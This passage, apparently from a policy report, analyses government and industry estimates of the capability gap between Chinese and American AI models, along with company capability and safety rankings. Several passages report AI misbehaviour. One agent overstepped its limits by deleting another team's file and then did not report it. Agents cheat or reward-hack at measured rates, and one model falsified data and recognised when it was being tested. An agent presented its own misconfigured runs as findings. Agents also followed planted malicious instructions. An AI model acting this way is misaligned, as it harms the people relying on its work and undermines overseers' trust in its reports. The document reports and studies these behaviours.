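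The centre published the evaluations of Chinese models discussed here under its old name. By December 2026, NIST was calling it CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full title. President Trump wants people to call AI "SI", for "Super Intelligence", a campaign Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

### Six evaluations in a year

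| Published | Chinese model | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of R1 | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well below leading US models on cybersecurity |
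| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Best open-weight model on cybersecurity |

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. In security tests, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

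In December, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which was a little ungenerous. The score rose from 37% to 51% on one of the two cybersecurity tests, though it stayed at 40% on the other. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, the highest of the seven models compared.

After its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI stopped leading with an estimate of the lag in months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) instead reported that the model performed similarly to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. Readers who look up the American models' release dates get lags of about six and four months, respectively.

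The US and British governments evaluated Kimi K3 jointly and published the results a week after Moonshot released the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cybersecurity. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. The institutes cautioned that their overall cybersecurity rating for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark. They gave no estimate of how far it trailed American models overall, although its release had cast doubt on the eight-month figure.

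### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the results on one ability scale using a form of item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one exam question, whereas CAISI estimates a difficulty for each task.

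On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time. Among American models, V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The stated margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, but it doesn't cover the choice of tests. That choice matters because three of the nine tests account for nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6: PortBench (software engineering), ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity).

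| Average score | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 76% | 56% | 41% |
| The other six tests | 92% | 87% | 88% |

On the other six tests, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older. The three difficult tests could still be fair. All three models scored above 90% on every mathematics test, so those tests could hardly separate them, and a harder test will naturally show a larger gap. But a reader who cares mostly about science and mathematics has good reason to think that V4 Pro was less than eight months behind.

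### What secret tests gain and lose

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests, meaning the evaluators don't publish the questions. CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, and a few outside parties may have seen them.

Keeping a test secret stops a developer from training on its answers, whether deliberately or by accidentally including them in text collected from the internet. A model that has seen a test can score well without having the skill it measures. The results for GLM-5.2 show why evaluators worry about this. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. On PortBench, CAISI found that it scored 42%, well below the 60% scored by the older Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, GLM-5.2 and Opus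 4.6 were only about four points apart.

One would expect that pattern if Chinese developers had tuned their models to public tests, but it isn't proof that they did. PortBench may be harder, or may require a skill these models lack. V4 Pro was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark, so exposure to the answers can't explain the whole gap.

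Because PortBench is secret, outsiders can't check it for ambiguous questions or scoring mistakes, and DeepSeek can't rerun the test to dispute the result. In May, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description later. ARC-AGI-2 is a little easier to check independently because an organization outside the government holds the puzzles.

Secrecy may also protect the test from Chinese developers more than from American ones. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it rented but reached the American models through online services, so it shared its questions with outside services only when it tested American models. There is no sign that anyone misused the questions, but a held-out test becomes less secret as evaluators repeatedly send it to a company's servers.

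### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's own technical paper also gave an estimate, putting V4 roughly three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the real gap is probably at least about that large.

CAISI compared its estimate of an eight-month lag with DeepSeek's test scores, not with DeepSeek's written estimate. CAISI read those scores as placing V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. That comparison suggests a disagreement of six months, but CAISI's estimate differs from DeepSeek's written one by only two to five months.

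Judging by the earlier comparison of open and closed models, the choice between public and secret tests produces a difference of about that size, so DeepSeek and CAISI could both have reported their results honestly.

### Objections to the choice of tests

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. That is the right way to address the obvious suspicion that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly, but readers have to trust that CAISI did so. They could verify it if CAISI published a dated list of benchmarks beforehand, much as Fernández Domingos and Han registered a plan before their experiment.

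One of CAISI's charts weakens the point because neither half of it is a neutral sample. One half shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, on which V4 Pro looks roughly level, and the other shows benchmarks from CAISI's set on which V4 Pro lags. The nine-test table is fairer because it includes the four tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

CAISI's decision to give every domain equal weight is another judgement, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one new test each. If only the nine tests counted, the three on which V4 Pro did worst would carry half of the total weight. CAISI also ran only part of the cybersecurity test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score.

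The GLM-5.2 evaluation suggests how much this could matter. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro took eight of the same tests and scored within about two points of each other on seven. GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher on the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December. Between the two evaluations, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, and added a new cybersecurity benchmark. Some of the four-month jump probably came from that change. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the scale, a small gain in ability could also account for part of it. Either way, the difference between the eight-month and six-month estimates doesn't show that China gained two months on the United States that spring.

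CAISI's published method addresses some technical complaints. An evaluator can make a model look weak by running it badly, so CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. It also gave all the models the same agent software and the same budget on each test. The GPQA-Diamond check is reassuring about how the model was run on short questions, but less so for long programming tasks, where the agent software matters more. Prompt wording can also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

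### The cost comparison

CAISI reported cost separately from ability. It looked for American models that were about as good as V4 Pro and not much more expensive, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

| Price per million tokens (pieces of text) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
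|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the system has already stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro's cost advantage over GPT-5.4 mini depends on the job. New input costs more than twice as much with V4 Pro, but stored input costs about a fifth as much, so V4 Pro will tend to be cheaper for an agent that rereads the same files many times.

One objection to the selection rule is that it excludes the expensive American models against which V4 Pro would save the most. Michael Horowitz, one of three fellows who assessed V4 for the Council on Foreign Relations, described it as at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. The rule makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest model of a given quality. But CAISI filtered by price per token, and a model with expensive tokens can still be cheap if it needs fewer of them to finish a job.

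CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, although customers pay for failed attempts too. On the cybersecurity test, both models failed about two thirds of the time. CAISI left both held-out tests out of the comparison, one because its cost method couldn't handle the scoring and the other because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. It disclosed all of these choices in the published notes but didn't show how much the result would change under different ones.

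### A government measuring its rival

CAISI has access that most evaluators lack. For its GLM-5.2 evaluation, it tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer filters that block dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. It also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

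With the filters off, CAISI can compare the models' full abilities, which is the right comparison for deciding who is ahead. But an ordinary attacker can't use GPT-5.5 without its filters, while anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the gap between what attackers can get from American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap CAISI measured.

According to the same NIST page, the centre is responsible for ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Lutnick said of the first evaluation that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department also administers the controls on selling advanced chips to China, so when it evaluates Chinese models it is partly judging the effects of its own policy.

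It's less clear which way this interest would push the figures, because officials could use either result. A long lead suggests that the chip controls are working, and a short one is an argument for tightening them.

Some of CAISI's published results favor Chinese models. Although it found in 2025 that a comparable American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best, it reported seven months later that the Chinese model was usually cheaper. It also found that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2. Its estimates roughly agree with those of others. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag by seven months on average, and UK AISI independently found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. So there's little reason to think that CAISI distorted the numbers. The official statement was more partisan than the results, but the pages on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2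 and Kimi K3 contain no similar statements.

Companies with a commercial interest also use CAISI's findings. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI's September evaluation when it criticizes GLM-5.3's weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, so a government's figure makes the criticism more persuasive than Anthropic's tests alone would.

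In China, the government-linked research institute CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. Most of CAICT's published results don't identify the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. That protects Chinese companies from embarrassment, but customers can't tell which models to avoid.

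### Whether a reported lead calms or provokes

A report that the United States is eight months ahead could make Americans relax, make China push harder, or both. The evidence is thin.

Investors seem calmer when they believe the US is ahead. DeepSeek's R1 caused a brief fall in American stock markets in January 2025, when many people thought China was catching up. Markets reacted less to V4. But investors were responding to the models themselves, and may have become used to Chinese releases.

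Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that V4 showed the American lead was holding at about seven months, and that closing loopholes in the chip controls could extend it to years. His colleague Jessica Brandt wanted the government to consider sanctions on companies that distil American models. Both wrote before CAISI published its figure, so they weren't reacting to it, and they may have held these views anyway. Still, they treated a comfortable lead as a reason to extend it, whereas the government in the earlier hypothetical example used its lead to make time for safety work. If real governments do what McGuire and Brandt recommend, much of the benefit in that example disappears.

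DeepSeek had already admitted to a lag of three to six months, so CAISI's estimate of eight months can't have shocked its engineers. It may have shocked officials, but there is no good evidence that it led any Chinese company or ministry to spend more or take more risks. Chinese readers may also have seen a quite different figure, such as the 3% gap reported in China Daily.

### Reporting abilities instead of rank

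A safety institute can report what a model can do without saying who is ahead, as UK AISI and CAISI did in part of their joint evaluation of Kimi K3. In one test, the model attempted a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten tries. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the evaluators concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without help, once someone had given it initial access.

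This is an absolute result because it describes how a model performs on a fixed test, so it stays true when a competitor releases something better. It is also more useful than a relative estimate to a company's security staff, who need to know whether a model could break into a network like theirs. A model eight months behind the frontier could be harmless or very dangerous, depending on what frontier models could do eight months ago.

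A rival learns less about its own position from an absolute result, unless it can run its models on the same test. But the result does show that such an attack is possible, which could encourage the rival to try for the same ability. Absolute tests also stop being useful once models succeed every time, because they can't show whether the next model is better. Four closed models had already completed the same simulated attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

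Some reports of absolute performance let readers work out a ranking. The number of steps Kimi K3 completed was an absolute measure, but the institutes printed the American average next to it. The British institute's July estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones was explicitly relative. Defenders need such a comparison to know how soon attackers will get an ability that only closed models have now.

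In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Defenders can use this comparison to see how fast the danger from a freely available model is growing, and it doesn't require an American model.

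## Rankings of AI companies by capability and by safety

A national gap reflects what a few companies have released, and several publishers rank those companies directly. Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose scores Raschka used, ranks them with its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company is confident that its index is the most useful metric for comparing language models.

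### Three weeks at the top of one index

In autumn 2026, three companies released models that went into the index's top three within weeks of one another.

| Date (2026) | Model | Company | Score | Rank on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | 1 |
| About November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 1 |
| About November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 2 |
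| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 3 |

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon came first in four of the nine tests. On the knowledge-work test, it was behind Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, so most people couldn't use the top-ranked model. Three weeks later, Carbon was fourth at best, behind models that included Google's Neon.

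Carbon led its nearest rivals by only one or two points, and in July Artificial Analysis (2026) had described two Claude models one point apart as "effectively tied". Fable 5.2 had a clearer lead, but only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it tied with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). At maximum, Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026), while Neon took about 21 minutes and cost $6.44 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A buyer who chose by rank alone would pay about four times Neon's price for four more points.

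Changes to the index can also erase a lead. In September, many comparisons put Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 66 to 61. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that these scores came from an outdated version of the index and that both models scored 53 on the current version.

### How companies use the ranks

Companies prepare for the index before launching a model. Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access to Claude Fable 5 in June, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation" of Fable 5.1. As a result, Fable 5.1 had a score on its release day. OpenAI included the index in its launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose those charts to flatter its models, and he found the first one comical because it showed the cost of Fable 5.2 at maximum.

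A company can also ignore an unfavorable ranking in its advertising. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model, although OpenAI's own tables ranked it fourth on the Intelligence Index, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out.

It is harder to show that ranks affect release dates. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese business article, reported that Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about three hours before its parent company Alphabet's quarterly earnings call. Google may have wanted investors to hear that it ranked first, but that is a guess. If that was the plan, it didn't prevent a fall in Alphabet's shares, which dropped by more than 10% at one point in after-hours trading. Alphabet had also reported disappointing advertising revenue and negative free cash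 flow of about $9 billion.

Le Recul describes GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, as OpenAI's response to Fable 5.1, released on September 1. OpenAI can't have built a model in two days, so at most it changed the release date. Google alone released four models in seven weeks that autumn, and at that pace rival launches will often fall close together by chance. No public evidence so far links a skipped safety test to a place on the index, which is the harm one would look for based on the race models.

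### What a single rank hides

In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the hand-graded tasks and Astra averaged 65%.

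Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained the grading in *We tried to automate Epoch*, after a first round in October. The score is the percentage of listed requirements that the work meets. Epoch AI would be happy to hand a task over to a model that scored 100% on it, while a manager would reject work that scored 65% or send it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

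GPT-6 Astra had also scored 65% in October, level with Fable 5.1. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's next model gained several points on the Intelligence Index but did not improve on Epoch AI's work. One plausible reason is that most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, while much of Epoch AI's work is open-ended. This fits Mowshowitz's impression that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

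The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on the benchmark but calls it bad at software engineering. Hand grading doesn't make this ranking definitive, because the tasks come from a single small research organization.

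| Measure | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, maximum settings | 65 | 62 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | roughly tied | roughly tied |
| Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx | behind Astra | first |

Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The overall order would have misled a company choosing a coding assistant.

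### Months behind, company by company

A rank also doesn't show how far apart companies are. One calculation, using data up to February 2026, converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into how many months each company had trailed the frontier. It assumes the frontier has risen in a straight line since April 2024, by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. A company whose best released model is 5 points below the line is therefore four months behind.

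| Company | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 | 7.2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Meta | 5.0 | 19.5 |

A negative lag means the company was ahead of the trend line. Lag compares a company with that line, not with its best rival, so a company could have the world's best model and still count as slightly behind.

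The range for each company is wide because a single release can remove most of its lag. Anthropic's longest and shortest lags both date from February 2025, which suggests that one model cut its lag from 7.1 months to 1.2. DeepSeek's lag fell from 11.9 months to 1.8 between December 2024 and January 2025. Meta's lag reached 19.5 months in February 2026, which partly reflects how long it had gone without releasing a strong model. Eight months later, its Muse Wonder beat Carbon on Artificial Analysis's knowledge-work test.

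The straight line fits the frontier's past scores well, with an *R*² of 0.94, but the estimates in months are still rough. In the calculation's worked example, a score of 137.5 corresponds to February 2025. At 1.25 points a month, the line would reach about 145 that August, so GPT-5's score of 150 would put it four months ahead, but the table never shows OpenAI more than 1.6 months ahead. A reader also objected that Epoch AI's index may underrate Anthropic, because benchmark results contain a second pattern, specific to Claude models, that a single score leaves out.

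### Two ways to rank safety

None of these figures shows how carefully a company works or how its models behave. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to measure model behavior. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a good score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios, with five repeats of every variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

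GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. One of the experts, Robert Trager, is a co-author of the race models by Emery-Xu and Stafford.

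| Company | Safety index grade, July 2026 | Cheating rates, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The two rankings put different companies first, which is reasonable because they measure different things. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Gray Swan's cheating rates are for particular models, and the rates for Google's models range from 8% to almost 63%. A single rate for Google would therefore mean very little, and a buyer should look up the exact model.

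The institute's grades also depend on what its reviewers value. They lowered companies' grades for weakening promises to pause development and for doing military work. Someone who thinks it is pointless for a company to promise to pause while others continue would grade the same evidence differently.

### Competing on safety, or on the test

Ideally, a safety ranking would make companies compete to be safer, but they already compete to appear safe. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the best-aligned in the world as well as the most intelligent. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Both claims came before Gray Swan's tracker, so the tracker can't have caused them.

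*Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* (杨, 2026) reports that Google's launch results for Carbon included a 0.0% rate of successful cheating on one coding benchmark. Gray Swan's 8.0% figure for the later Neon doesn't refute that result, since it comes from a different model and a different test, but it suggests that a clean result on one benchmark is a poor guide to results on another.

A model can also do well on a test because it notices that it is being tested. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor but recognized far more often that it was under evaluation. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the model plausibly also notices tests without saying so in its reasoning. That would be hard to prove. Keeping test items private,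 as Gray Swan does, doesn't stop a model from recognizing that a scenario looks artificial.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how well the evaluator detects cheating. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses an automated monitor and treats its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee agreed that a low cheating rate isn't the same as alignment, but insisted that Astra was more aligned than its predecessor. Days before Gray Swan's launch, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, which Gray Swan then ranked first, seemed "pretty misaligned" and very good at producing what an AI grader would like.

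A company could improve its grade on the safety index by publishing a safety framework, without making its models any safer. The institute lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and tells several of them to publish a full framework. But it also found that published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute also asks for more demanding changes, such as removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the company's safety advisers.

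### What happened after poor scores

Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved after a bad grade. In the first edition, in 2024, Meta failed and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026, Meta had published a more detailed framework and risen to fourth, from sixth in the previous edition.

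The index may have had little to do with Meta's rise. Five companies, including Meta, published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta also rose partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. There is no public evidence that any company changed a safety practice because of a poor grade. The institute listed no progress for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that failed in July.

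The top-ranked companies got worse on one important measure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. A ranking can't show this kind of decline, because the order stays the same if every company gets worse together. OpenAI's grade did slip, from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July.

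Some companies justified the change by pointing to their competitors. They may be copying one another, as players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. A report that all the leaders have dropped a promise could embarrass them, or it could reassure the next company that dropping it is normal. Reporting a good practice at a named competitor carries less of this risk.

### Who can act on a company's rank

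Nobody is in charge of "American AI", so nobody is accountable for whether its lead is eight months or two. Governments can respond to a national gap, but most other people can do little with it. They can do more with a company's rank. A business can refuse to deploy a model that cheats in half its runs, and an engineer can turn down a job at a company with an F. A regulator can also follow up on a specific finding. For example, the institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and a regulator could require the company to answer.

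Investors can also act on rankings, though Alphabet's shares fell on the day Carbon took first place, which suggests that investors were responding to other things. Capability rankings help more modestly, by letting outsiders check advertising claims such as OpenAI's.

The capability and cheating ranks don't cover internal models, whose risks the institute wants OpenAI to assess before its own staff use them widely.

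## The release of Kimi K3 and the use of gap estimates in policy

The release of Kimi K3 is the closest thing to a real test of how governments and companies react to news of near-parity between Chinese and American models. Moonshot AI announced the model on July 16, 2026. Rankings that day put it close to the best American models, and responses followed for weeks.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model so far. Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for the model, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

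### A lead "erased"

In Arena's blind votes, developers preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) added that Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, when the oldest of those three models was seven weeks old.

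Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* then said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It said US policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and cited CAISI's figure of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Further down, it noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems that could restore some of the lead.

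Other commentators soon published estimates of the gap. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted the shortest estimate, from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested the gap was a few months, and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was longer.

| Estimate | Kimi K3's lag |
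|---|---|
| Fedasiuk, quoted by Flanders-China | "a matter of weeks" |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis scores | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Interconnects | perhaps 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's method | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mowshowitz | at least 4 months, probably about 6 |

Much of this spread comes from the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index, according to scaling01, and coding was one of Kimi K3's strengths. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks included no cybersecurity tests and no serious mathematics.

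The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested cybersecurity a week later. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the strongest American models hijacked the target about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's overall score on the benchmark was 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model.

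According to Epoch AI's later data, the release of Kimi K3 cut China's lag behind the United States from 7.1 months to 4.4. The model erased the American lead only in some kinds of coding.

### What people responded to

Before July, most published views held that the American lead was comfortable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more" (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). CAISI published its eight-month figure on May 1. A week before K3's release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder, *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six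 months, according to Gordon, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027.

The table shows the main responses and what each one relied on.

| Date (2026) | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Investors sold chip and AI shares | The model and its price, according to reporters |
| July 17 | Xi Jinping, China's president, promised continued support for open-source AI | Neither |
| July 17 | David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned against regulating AI | Published rankings |
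| By July 21 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation | Neither |
| July 21 | Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said officials were examining Chinese AI development | Neither |
| July 23 | A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned chips and distilling American models | The model |
| July 28 | The press reported a debate over banning Chinese open models | The model |
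| August 13 | Representative Ro Khanna questioned the Commerce Department | An estimate of three to six months, and the joint test |

Share prices fell sharply, but not only because of Kimi K3. TSMC, the leading chipmaker, lost 7%, and SoftBank, which investors often treat as a proxy for OpenAI, lost 9%. Gordon reported that a selloff in chip shares was already under way. According to KRDO, Alphabet had dropped 4% the day before, after reports that it was delaying a flagship model. Z.ai, one of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, fell most, by almost 30%. Investors probably thought Moonshot would take Z.ai's customers, since a general belief that China had caught up would not explain that fall.

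Sacks made the clearest racing argument. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he cites Kimi K3's first place in Arena's front-end ranking and says that American regulation is "how you lose the AI race". He was responding partly to plans for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government power to block models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks used a published ranking to oppose a safety measure, as critics of publication would predict. But Axios notes that he had advocated the same policy for years, and he is an AI investor as well as an adviser.

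Others drew different lessons from the release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned how much American companies were spending.

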